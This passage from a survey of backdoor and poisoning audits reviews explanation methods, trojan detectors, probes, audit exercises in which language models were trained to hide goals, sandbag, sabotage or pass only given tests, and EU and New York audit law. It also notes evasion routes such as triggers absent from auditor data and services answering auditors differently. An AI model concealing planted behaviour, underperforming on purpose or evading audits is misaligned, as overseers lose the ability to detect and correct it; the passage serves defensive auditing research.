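Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, that the model might rely on spurious cues. Participants saw either the predictions alone or the predictions with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

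| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who were both warned and shown concept activation rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, none of the explanations led people to reject it, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none was effective. That is perhaps slightly too harsh, because unwarned participants who saw SmoothGrad or concept activation gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, one point below the normal model, whereas those who saw only predictions gave both a 4. But a median of 3 is no basis for rejecting a model, and people who saw influential training examples gave every model a 3.

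The study tested spurious cues without an adversary. Its training method resembled data poisoning, since the researchers added a cue to the images of one class, but nobody tried to hide the cue. A real hospital tag would also appear in many ordinary test images, where an attentive auditor might notice it. An attacker can pick a cue that never appears in the auditor's images, so the results without a warning about the cue probably overstate how well explanations detect backdoors.

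### Why ordinary inputs reveal little

Integrated gradients cannot reveal the bank's backdoor on ordinary applications, however many explanations the auditor reads. If neither ending, 417 or 883, is present, a and b are 0 all along the line from the baseline, so both cues receive an attribution of 0. The result is the same if only the requested amount has the right ending, because b stays at 0 and so does 10ab.

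The auditor also has to ask about the right output, because an explanation of a refusal need not mention a cue that leads to approval. With concept activation, an auditor could in principle test for "amounts ending in 417", but the two fields have a million possible combinations of endings. Training-example ranking has the same limitation, because the most influential records for an ordinary approval will usually be other ordinary approvals.

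### Seven explanation methods on 36 backdoored models

An auditor who investigates a suspicious decision may already have the triggered input. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, tested how well heatmaps work in this situation. They planted backdoors in 36 image classifiers of three common designs. Half of the models had a single trigger, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, that led to one class. The others had eight small triggers that differed in colour, shape or texture, each leading to a different class. The researchers applied seven explanation methods to pictures that contained a trigger and had fooled the model.

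They drew a box around the part that each method highlighted and compared it with the true position of the trigger:

overlap = area that both boxes share / area that at least one box covers

They also replaced the highlighted part with the pixels from the same area of the original picture. The recovery rate is the share of pictures that the model then classified correctly.

No method was best for every model. Average overlap ranged from 0.02 to 0.80 across the methods and single-trigger models. LIME had the best recovery rate, but the rate fell as the trigger grew. It averaged about 94% for squares of 20 pixels, 84% for 40 pixels and 67% for 60 pixels on single-trigger models. For models with eight triggers, it was at least 96% in 16 of 18 cases.

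Lin and colleagues write that one method, apparently LIME, uncovers the entire trigger. It does so in some pictures, but its overlap on the single-trigger models averages only about 0.43. A box can have a low overlap because it is too large, in which case it may still cover the whole trigger, and this would explain some high recovery rates. When part of a trigger remained, it was sometimes enough to fool the model, so a defender cannot rely on cleaning incoming pictures by cutting out whatever the heatmap highlights. The recovery test also used the original picture, which a defender wouldn't have.

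Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* that features other than the trigger may have contributed to the change in prediction in the 2020 test. If so, the test would penalize a method for correctly highlighting those features. They rated tests of attribution methods on four criteria, such as whether the true explanation is known, and gave existing tests 2 to 3 points out of 4 and their own test 3.5. They excluded LIME and similar methods as unreliable and slow, so their test does not settle whether LIME deserves its good results.

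Yang and colleagues also show that a heatmap can change noticeably depending on whether the software displays signed attributions or only their size. Two auditors could therefore use the same method on the same picture and suspect different things.

### Comparing many explanations

A program can compare far more explanations than a person can read, and it can compute explanations for classes that the model did not choose. *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) uses such a program to look for backdoors without any triggered inputs. The detector takes clean pictures and computes a heatmap for every class, showing which pixels would raise the score for that class. In a traffic-sign model with 43 classes, each picture produces 43 heatmaps.

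The detector reduces the heatmaps for each class to three numbers. Sparseness measures the total strength of the highlighting, smoothness measures how much it changes between neighbouring pixels, and persistence measures how much it changes from one picture to another. The class a trigger leads to should have unusually low values, because its heatmaps highlight the same small area whatever the picture contains. The detector adds up the three numbers with fixed weights and flags a class if its total is a low outlier, using an anomaly index with a threshold of 2, much like the one in Neural Cleanse.

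Huang and colleagues tested NeuronInspect on 20 traffic-sign models, each with a trigger patch 6 to 14 pixels wide. NeuronInspect identified the right class in all 20, with an index of at least 3.0. Neural Cleanse identified the right class in 13, but also flagged a wrong class in two of these. It flagged only wrong classes in two other models and nothing in the remaining five. All seven failures involved patches of 12 or 14 pixels, which are hard for Neural Cleanse to detect because it searches for small masks. NeuronInspect took 54 seconds per model, compared with 557 for Neural Cleanse. It also found backdoors in four models that classify handwritten digits.

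These results provide almost no evidence about false alarms, because the researchers reported only one clean model for each task. The clean digit model had an index of 1.77, fairly close to the threshold. The detector's success also depended on how it combined its measurements. On one traffic-sign model, sparseness and smoothness each missed the backdoor when used alone, while persistence found the right class but also flagged two wrong ones. The weights on these measurements differed between the two tasks, and a defender with an unfamiliar model may not know how to set them.

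A statistical comparison of many heatmaps can detect tampering that a single heatmap doesn't reveal, because averaging reduces random variation. Suppose a backdoor shifts some property of a class's heatmaps by half the standard deviation between pictures. Nobody would notice this in a single heatmap. But if the pictures vary independently, averaging over 100 of them cuts the random variation to a tenth, which makes the shift five times as large as the remaining noise. The defender can use the other classes as a baseline and so does not need a clean model.

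Averaging helps only if the backdoor has some effect on ordinary inputs. In the loan example, the cues have an attribution of exactly 0 on every ordinary application, so their average is also 0. Detectors such as NeuronInspect rely on training to leave connections that, unlike the term 10ab, also affect ordinary inputs.

### A larger test of the same idea

Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, also found such traces, and they tested their detector on thousands of models. They argue that if a trigger still works after small changes, training tends to concentrate its effect in a few neurons. Some of these neurons also respond to ordinary features, so clean inputs can reveal them. For each class, the detector

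1. computes which neurons in the last hidden layer contribute most to that class's score on clean pictures, including pictures of other classes;
2. forces these neurons to high values, starting with the top-ranked ones;
3. records how quickly the model's accuracy falls.

In a backdoored model, accuracy tends to drop sharply after only a few neurons are forced, because forcing them has the same effect as the trigger. A second network, trained on clean and backdoored models, uses the accuracy curves for all the classes to classify the model as clean or backdoored.

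The detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.95 on simple digit classifiers when it used integrated gradients for attribution. On the first three rounds of the TrojAI programme, it scored 0.89, 0.75 and 0.72. Neural Cleanse scored 0.50, 0.63 and 0.61 on the same rounds, so it did no better than guessing on the first. Sikka and colleagues ran these tests themselves on public models and used 80% of each collection for training, so the results are not equivalent to those of a blind test by NIST.

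The detector's performance depended heavily on the type of backdoor. In the second round, a variant of the detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.83 for coloured polygons but 0.65 for filters over the whole picture. It scored 0.95 when the trigger worked on every class, 0.63 when it worked on two classes and 0.55 when it worked on one. The detector would therefore do little better than chance against an attacker who only needs to change the meaning of stop signs. It scored 0.62 when the attacker had poisoned less than 29% of the training data and 0.78 when the share was higher.

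### Linear probes in the TrojAI programme

TrojAI's evaluators trained probes on language models to recognise inputs that activated a known backdoor, whereas a scanner looks for backdoored models. They used 40 models that had learned to produce a fixed response after a fixed trigger phrase. For each backdoor, they collected texts with and without the trigger, recorded the activations at the last token, and trained a separate probe for each layer.

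Reese and colleagues report a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993 for the best probe for each backdoor. These figures are slightly too high because the evaluators chose the best layer using the test data. The bias is probably small, since most probes did about equally well from the fourth layer onwards.

A probe might recognise only the last word of the trigger phrase, so the evaluators also ran a version in which the clean texts ended with that word. Probes on the model's input then did no better than guessing, as expected, but probes on the best later layers were as accurate as before. This suggests that the later probes detected the model's reaction to the complete trigger.

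The method of poisoning explained most of the differences in how easily backdoors were detected. The best probes averaged 0.998 when the planted response had always come directly after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it had appeared anywhere later in the text. Backdoors with higher attack success rates were also easier to detect overall, but this pattern was much weaker among backdoors planted in the same way.

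All of this required labelled examples of the triggered behaviour. A defender with enough examples to train a probe usually knows the trigger, and if the trigger is a fixed phrase, a text search would find it with less effort. Probes would be more useful for triggers whose wording varies, but the evaluators did not test any such triggers.

The evaluators also tried sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's activations into many features and do not need labelled examples. Ideally, some of these features correspond to recognisable ideas, and one might correspond to the backdoor. The evaluators compared one clean and one poisoned question-answering model, using the trigger "playfully" and the harmless word "talkative" as a control. In several layers, the difference in features between texts with and without the trigger was larger in the poisoned model than in the clean one, but the same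 was true for the control word, so the result was inconclusive. Some of the audit agents covered in the next section also use interpretability tools.

### Can people recognise a recovered trigger?

A method that reconstructs a trigger helps an auditor most if people can tell what the result shows. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) measured this for nine methods, using an image classifier with known backdoors. The triggers were patches, such as a smiley; ordinary objects, such as a fork; and visual styles applied to the whole picture, such as wood grain. Nine groups of 100 people each saw the output of one method and had to choose the true trigger from eight options. A tenth group of 100 saw the output of all nine.

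The best result was 49% correct, compared with 12.5% for guessing. If everyone who did not recognise a trigger guessed at random, about 42% of the answers reflected real recognition. An auditor's task would be harder because there would be no list of options to choose from.

A 2024 contest invited teams to beat this score on the same 12 backdoors. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry set a new record. Its method trains an image generator to produce patches that push the classifier towards the target class without resembling it.

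Reese and colleagues give detailed results for FEUD, the entry with the second-highest average, which some of the TrojAI evaluators built. FEUD reconstructs a rough trigger, has a second model describe it in words, and uses an image generator to make a clearer picture from the rough trigger and the description. The table shows how many of the 100 people recognised each trigger.

| Type of trigger | Recognised by | Average |
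|---|---|---|
| Patch | Clownfish 92%, smiley 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
| Object | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, doughnut 76%, apple 3% | 63% |
| Style | Jelly beans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |

The average for styles is exactly chance, and most of the other entries also did badly on them. People did far worse than chance on the apple, which FEUD had described as a blue and green object in someone's hands. A clear but wrong picture can evidently mislead an auditor more than no picture.

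The contest also included four backdoors whose secret triggers were ordinary objects (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). Teams could use any method to identify the triggers. Two of the five entries found all four, two found three, and one found only the spoon. The backdoors were fairly weak, with attack success rates between 18% and 40%, so such tools can find a trigger that does not work every time.

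Both entries that found all four compared the suspect model with a clean one. One of them, TextCAVs, is a form of concept activation that needs only the name of a concept, not example pictures. It searches a long list of words for concepts that affect the suspect model more than the clean one. This partly solves the problem Adebayo's auditors had, because a program can test many concepts that nobody had a reason to suspect. But the trigger still has to be on the list, and the auditor needs a trustworthy clean model, which is hard to get unless the suspect model is a modified public one.

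Casper and colleagues conclude that current tools can help people find patch and object triggers, but that style triggers remain hard to find. No entry was best in every respect, and in the earlier experiments combinations of methods tended to beat any single one. This is a reason to use several tools on the same model, especially ones that work differently. However, the teams knew that the model contained backdoors and which class each one led to. A buyer would have to search every class, and on a clean model these tools would still produce pictures that someone might mistake for a trigger.

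### Checking an explanation against the model's behaviour

Models can be trained to give misleading explanations, so an auditor should treat a heatmap or a recovered trigger as a lead and test it on the model itself. Adebayo and colleagues tested their models this way, adding the spurious cue to other images to establish which models relied on it. An auditor can run the test just by querying the model, and the result does not depend on whether the explanation was accurate.

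This test can rule out false leads. If a heatmap highlights a hospital tag but adding the tag to 200 other images changes none of the answers, the model probably does not rely on the tag alone. The auditor should also try combinations, since 417 would not affect the bank's classifier without 883. The test cannot find a cue that is hidden from the explanation or that the auditor never suspected, and a remote service can defeat it by answering auditors differently from customers.

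## Audit exercises on language models with planted behaviour

In an audit exercise, one team plants a behaviour in a language model, and another team or an AI agent has to find out what it is. The auditors usually start without a triggered input or a particular cue to look for. They can question the model and use any other tools the rules allow. Because the first team knows what it planted, it can score the auditors' findings.

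### Exercises with human auditors

Samuel Marks and co-authors proposed this format in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that rates answers during training, then trained it further to conceal this goal. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the goal. Because the model did have a hidden goal, the exercise could not measure how often such teams would accuse a clean model.

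Later exercises included clean models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes one in which some models deliberately did worse on tests than they could. The auditors won only if they rated every such model at least 90% likely to be underperforming on purpose, rated every clean model at most 50% likely, and supported each accusation with evidence that a referee found reasonably clear. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify the underperforming models.

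The AI company Anthropic has tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They mixed these with two benign versions. An automated agent called Petri tested the models in a wide range of staged situations and scored the transcripts. One researcher then had two hours to read the agent's reports and any transcripts he chose.

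He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right one time in 32, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. The saboteur models also did nothing to conceal their sabotage.

Without the researcher, the agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and had usually flagged the individual transcripts correctly, but averaging the scores hid this evidence. The benign models also misbehaved occasionally, which raised the background level. An audit of this kind produces about 2,100 transcripts, so if five scored 10 for misbehaviour and the rest scored 1, the average would rise by only about 0.02. Auditors looking for a backdoor with a rare trigger should therefore read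 the most suspicious transcripts rather than rely on averages.

### Agents in place of human teams

A person can attempt an exercise only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start afresh each time, so researchers can compare tools over many runs. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that attempted the exercise by Marks and co-authors. It could chat with the model, search the training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, it found the hidden goal in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

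If runs were independent, five runs would produce at least one success about half the time. A low success rate per run is therefore tolerable if someone can tell the right answer from the wrong ones. Anthropic cautions that it developed the agent on the same exercise, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

A second agent found seven of ten planted behaviours by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel and producing many possibly worrying transcripts, which a person then had to review.

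### AuditBench

Most early exercises used only a handful of models. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56, each a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to show one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in many conversations, while others depend on the situation. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and another favours Russia's interests when the subject is foreign policy.

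The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it, such as reports of fictional tests. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder form of this training used only examples of evasive answers, while the stronger form also penalised admissions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two forms of concealment training produced 56 models.

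The researchers tested 13 configurations of an auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In every configuration, the agent could chat with the model and set the model's general instructions, and in all but one, it also had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to submit ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if a second AI system judged that at least one guess matched. In each configuration, the researchers ran the agent 16 times per model, for a total of 896 runs.

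The table shows the success rates for the plain agent and some of the tools, averaged over all 56 models.

| Tool added to plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

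The three best tools need no access to the weights, although an ordinary chat service may not offer them. In the first, text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In the second, it writes what a user might say next, and in the third, it continues an answer whose first words the auditor has chosen. Each method may bring out material that the model avoids in its normal answers. "Generated prompts" means that another AI system wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and returned all the results to the agent. When the agent wrote its own inputs, the same three methods achieved only 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than plain chat.

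The best tool, text completion with generated prompts, succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall, but its success rate varied widely between models. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with mild concealment training and 82.6% on those with strong concealment training. The overall rate therefore implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. On the demonstration-trained models with strong concealment training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

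The lower figure is probably the better guide for a defender, because someone who poisons fine-tuning data usually adds examples of the behaviour they want and has no reason to add thousands of documents describing it.

### Why interpretability tools helped only sometimes

Five of the configurations gave the agent access to the model's internal processing. One tool listed the features found by sparse autoencoders. Another, called an activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. On document-trained models with mild concealment training, the five configurations averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for plain chat. On demonstration-trained models with the same concealment training, they did about as well as plain chat. After strong concealment training, they did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse than plain chat.

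Sheshadri and colleagues do not establish the cause, but they point to earlier work in which simple interpretability methods could identify the subject of the training documents from a model's activations. A model trained on 40,000 reports about its own hostility to AI regulation may activate features for "regulation" even when the prompt is about something else. Demonstrations contain no such descriptions, so training on them may leave less for the tools to find.

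For example, the plain agent identified a document-trained model's hostility to AI regulation in one of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoders, it succeeded in eight runs because the features led it to ask about AI policy. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two query-based tools, so even here access to the weights was not essential.

The autoencoder and oracle tools examined activations on 50 general prompts, which would rarely include the situation that triggers a conditional behaviour. Explanations of ordinary inputs have the same weakness. None of the interpretability tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. When the agent could have the model write user messages from generated prompts, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models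 with mild concealment training.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by giving the tools' output directly to an AI classifier. Some tools that produced good evidence in these tests did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent sometimes ignored a useful tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never used the feature. When the agent could prefill answers, it often chose an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

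Other tools misled the agent. With the Petri transcripts, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it otherwise did, and many of its questions followed ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. The transcripts did help with some behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, which the agent identified in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for plain chat. But its successes on a behaviour concerning animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Steering towards honesty adds a direction to the model's activations that is meant to make its answers more truthful. Steered models often produced false confessions of faults, which the agent then investigated.

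In other cases, the agent saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. Its activations showed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

A tool's developers can therefore report a good score that an auditor using the tool will not match. For a defender, the safer test is to give the tool to the person or agent who will use it and count how often they reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues think part of this gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

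### No clean models in AuditBench

The success rates have no matching false positive rate, because every audited model had a planted behaviour. The agent had to submit ten guesses for each model and could not declare one clean, so on a clean model all ten would have been wrong. Even a successful run could include nine wrong guesses. A defender can use these results to choose tools, but not to estimate how reliable an alarm would be.

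An AI system scanned 11,060 transcripts for anything unrelated to the behaviours the researchers had planted, and found that some models finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. The cause was an error in the data for the stronger concealment training, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments, and the rates given here come from the repeated runs. The audit of outputs had uncovered a real fault in the training data, but the behaviour was easy to see because it appeared in about a fifth of the transcripts.

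### Agents that audit fine-tuning jobs

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune models on their own data. A customer can abuse this to remove a model's safeguards. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested whether an agent could catch such customers before the company makes the fine-tuned model available. Their agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, had access to the training data, the fine-tuned model and the original model. It gave each fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

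The test set had eight attacks and five benign jobs, and the agent audited each 20 times. The attacks included a backdoor, two ciphers, two jobs that taught the model to obey under particular instructions, and one in which only 1% of the examples were harmful. OpenAI's content filter flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets.

The table shows detection rates at three false positive rates. The tailored benchmark is a set of 330 harmful requests that the agent could adapt to test for suspected problems, for example by adding a trigger it had found in the data.

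| What the agent could use | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and queries | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, queries and tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| All of these, data summaries and a programming tool | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |
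| Data and queries, ten audits pooled | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% | 0.843 |

The headline detection rate, 56.2% at a 1% false positive rate, is fragile. It corresponds to 90 of 160 audits of attacks and one false alarm in 100 audits of benign jobs. A threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm would have caught only about ten of the 160. The benign audits also covered just five jobs, too few to represent the variety of a company's customers. Pooling the audits gave a more stable result, as a final agent that reviewed ten separate audits and investigated further detected about half of the attacks with no false alarms.

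With all tools and a 1% false positive rate, the agent caught every type of attack at least some of the time, but it caught subliminal learning least often. In this attack, the training data consist only of number sequences written by a misbehaving model. A reader would recognise nothing harmful in them, but a model trained on them can pick up the misbehaviour. Of the two ciphers, the one that resembled poetry was harder to detect than the one that replaced letters.

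The agent also tended to miss the job with 1% harmful data when it could only look at individual examples. The dataset had about 1,000 examples, so an agent that read 20 at random would have about an 18% chance of seeing a harmful one. The agent did detect the job when it had another model's summaries of the whole dataset.

The backdoor received some of the highest risk scores, but this may not be typical. Egler and colleagues suspect that the agent was trained on papers about similar backdoors. It might give a lower score to a backdoor with an unfamiliar trigger.

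Some false alarms were partly justified. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests, although its answers were of little use. The agent also gave high scores to a fine-tuning job on proteins and disease, apparently because it mistook the data for false medical information. As with natural trojans, whether such alarms are false depends on whether the company wants to detect bad intentions or weakened safeguards.

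An audit with data and queries cost about $1, while the fine-tuning cost $120 on average, so a company could afford to audit every job. But if one job in 1,000 were an attack, only about 5% of the alarms would be genuine at the 1% false positive rate. Egler and colleagues failed to distract the agent, though they expect a sophisticated attacker might succeed.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

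*Localize-and-Detect* presents an audit for companies that buy a fine-tuned model without its training data but can still query the base model. The audit looks for poisoning that makes a model insert certain content whenever it performs a particular task, such as mentioning Guatemala in every poem.

In the first stage, the auditor looks for the tasks that fine-tuning changed most. He gives both models the same prompts from 141 tasks, along with the same partial answers, and compares their probabilities for the next token. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, the difference is

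D = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. D is 0 if the models agree completely and about 0.69 if they never give probability to the same token. With only two possible tokens, D would be about 0.15 if one model gave the first token a probability of 60% and the other gave it 10%. The auditor averages D over all prompts for a task and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

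Harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, so the second stage examines what the model writes. The auditor collects 90 answers per task from each model and looks for strings that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's. The score for a string is

coverage = answers that contain it / all answers

with an extra rule that excludes words copied from the prompt. If any string reaches a coverage of 60%, the audit flags the model and reports the task.

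The researchers poisoned 108 models from each of two families, adding 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models | 108 | 108 |
| Poisoned task among the top three | 73 | 81 |
| Detected when the auditor knows the task | 64 | 68 |
| Correct task reported by the full audit | 56 | 61 |

The audit did better when the attack worked, reporting the correct task for 45 of the 53 Llama models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers. This is partly true by definition, because the audit raises an alarm at the same 60% threshold. Like the conformal test, it mostly detects attacks that are strong by its own measure, so a model that mentioned Guatemala in 40% of its poems would usually pass.

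The audit flagged one of the 30 clean models in the main set. Fine-tuning had taught that model to write "make sure" in most of its conversation summaries. With only 30 models, the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. On a further set of 48 clean models, the audit raised one or two false alarms, depending on the random seed.

The results also depended on what else the model had learned. With clean data from 20 tasks, as in the main experiments, the audit reported the correct task for eight of 12 poisoned models. With 40 or 100 tasks, it did so for at most two, because harmless changes filled the top three places. Keeping ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to eight, but the second stage then took 3.3 times as much work. The poisoned task also has to be among the 141 candidates. When it was removed from the list, the audit passed 100 of the 108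 Llama models as clean.

Access to the weights did not help much. Comparisons of the models' internal activations put the poisoned task in the top three for 25 or 29 of the 108 Llama models, while the comparison of probabilities did so for 73.

The researchers also trained 12 models the way an attacker who knew about the detector might. Only two of the attacks still worked, and the audit caught both. Two successful attacks are too few to show that the method is robust, and an earlier attack by the same researchers evaded the second stage and still worked.

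### How planted behaviour differs from real poisoning

In most of these exercises, the auditors knew what kind of problem to look for, and every model in AuditBench had a planted problem. Someone auditing a purchased model does not know whether there is anything to find, so has no clear point at which to stop.

The researchers also planted the behaviours more heavily than a real attacker might. The AuditBench models learned from thousands of conversations or documents devoted to one behaviour, in a short final round of training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such narrow training changes a small part of the model that is fairly easy to interpret, which may make the model easier to audit. None of these exercises included an attack on the initial training data, such as the 250-document attack.

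Most of the AuditBench behaviours also appear in situations an auditor might think of, such as a conversation about foreign policy. But an agent using ordinary chat would almost never guess an arbitrary trigger string. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes training a limited part of the suspect model on a small, fixed set of prompts and answers, which can bring out hidden behaviour without the trigger. This worked in controlled settings, but the researchers have not yet compared it with other auditing methods.

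The exercises may be harder than real cases in one respect. The AuditBench models were specifically trained to deny their behaviour when questioned. An attacker who can only add examples to someone else's dataset may be less successful at teaching a model to do this.

### What training data and a clean base model add

An auditor who can only query a model has to guess which situations to test, and the training data can suggest them. In the tests by Egler and colleagues, an agent that could only query the two models did little better than chance, with a ROC-AUC of 0.563, while one that could only read the data reached 0.849. An agent with both kinds of access could find a trigger or cipher in the data and then try it on the model. Anthropic also found that searching the training data was important in the hidden-goal exercise.

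Checking a random sample of training documents works best for small datasets. If 250 of 155 million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 20 has about a one in 31,000 chance of including any of them, so an agent that audits pretraining data would need a filter or a search tool to choose which documents to read.

A clean base model helps mainly by preventing false alarms. Without excluding strings that the base model also generated, the second stage of *Localize-and-Detect* detected 107 of the 108 poisoned Llama models when given the poisoned task, but it raised false alarms on 28 of the 30 clean models. Many strings recur because the task calls for them, and without the base model the auditor cannot tell these from planted ones.

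Comparing a model with its base model reveals only behaviour that differs between them. If someone poisoned the data before the base model's release, both models may show the planted behaviour, and the comparison will miss it. A similar problem arose by chance when the planted word was "Birds" and the task was to write verse. One model used the word in 92% of its poems, but the audit missed it because the base model also wrote about birds.

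## What compliance audits examine and what is known of their results

Unlike the auditors in these exercises, compliance auditors work through a list of requirements. They will find a backdoor only if a requirement leads them to examine the training data, the weights or an input that contains the trigger. Most of the laws and standards discussed here require none of these checks.

### Data poisoning in the EU AI Act

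Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to high-risk AI systems, mentions data poisoning by name. High-risk systems include those that judge people's creditworthiness, so the article would cover the bank's loan classifier. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines the article's wording in detail. The article requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. It also requires, where appropriate, technical measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs designed to fool the model, and attempts to extract confidential information.

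Article 15 does not prescribe a test. It only requires measures to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the Act allows some risk to remain. Nolte and colleagues say the requirements are lenient because nobody can anticipate every attack and attackers keep adapting to defences. A developer could therefore comply with Article 15 and still sell a model with an undetected backdoor.

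Nolte and colleagues interpret the article as requiring a separate assessment of each component, because it names training data, pre-trained components, the model and its inputs. Under this reading, a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model would have to check both the download and its own data. However, the paragraph on cybersecurity mentions only technical solutions, so it is unclear whether the Act also requires developers to have organisational defences against attacks, such as rules about who may edit a dataset.

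How thoroughly anyone checks for poisoning under the EU's AI Act will depend largely on what technical standards and cybersecurity certificates require. The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write specifications for robustness and cybersecurity by April 2025. Once the Commission accepts a standard, developers who follow it are presumed to comply with the Act. A certificate under the EU's separate Cybersecurity Act has the same effect for the requirements it covers.

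The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, provides two ways to establish that a system complies. In the first, called internal control, the provider (the company that sells the system or puts it into service under its own name) reviews its own documentation and declares the system compliant. In the second, an independent organisation called a notified body reviews the documentation and the provider's quality management. Providers of credit-scoring and hiring systems use internal control. Notified bodies deal mainly with biometric systems and with products, such as medical devices, that already needed outside approval.

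Internal control offers no protection against a dishonest provider. If the firm that trained the loan classifier sells it as its own product, the people who planted the backdoor also carry out the assessment. A notified body could do more, since it may inspect the training data where relevant and, if every other reasonable method has failed, the trained model and its parameters. But the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, so there is no track record yet.

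### Management standards and NIST's taxonomy

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work. Certifiers review policies, risk assessments and records, including records of where data came from. If a bank discovered false loan records, these records could help it find out who supplied them. But the certificate applies to the organisation's management, and certifiers do not have to test any particular model for backdoors.

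NIST's taxonomy of attacks describes poisoning and the known defences in far more detail. It is voluntary guidance, so an auditor can use it to decide what to look for, but a developer cannot pass or fail it.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has produced audits that researchers can study. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

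An independent auditor calculates how people of different sexes and races fare when employers use the tool. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain the two figures that the law requires:

selection rate = people selected / people who applied

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

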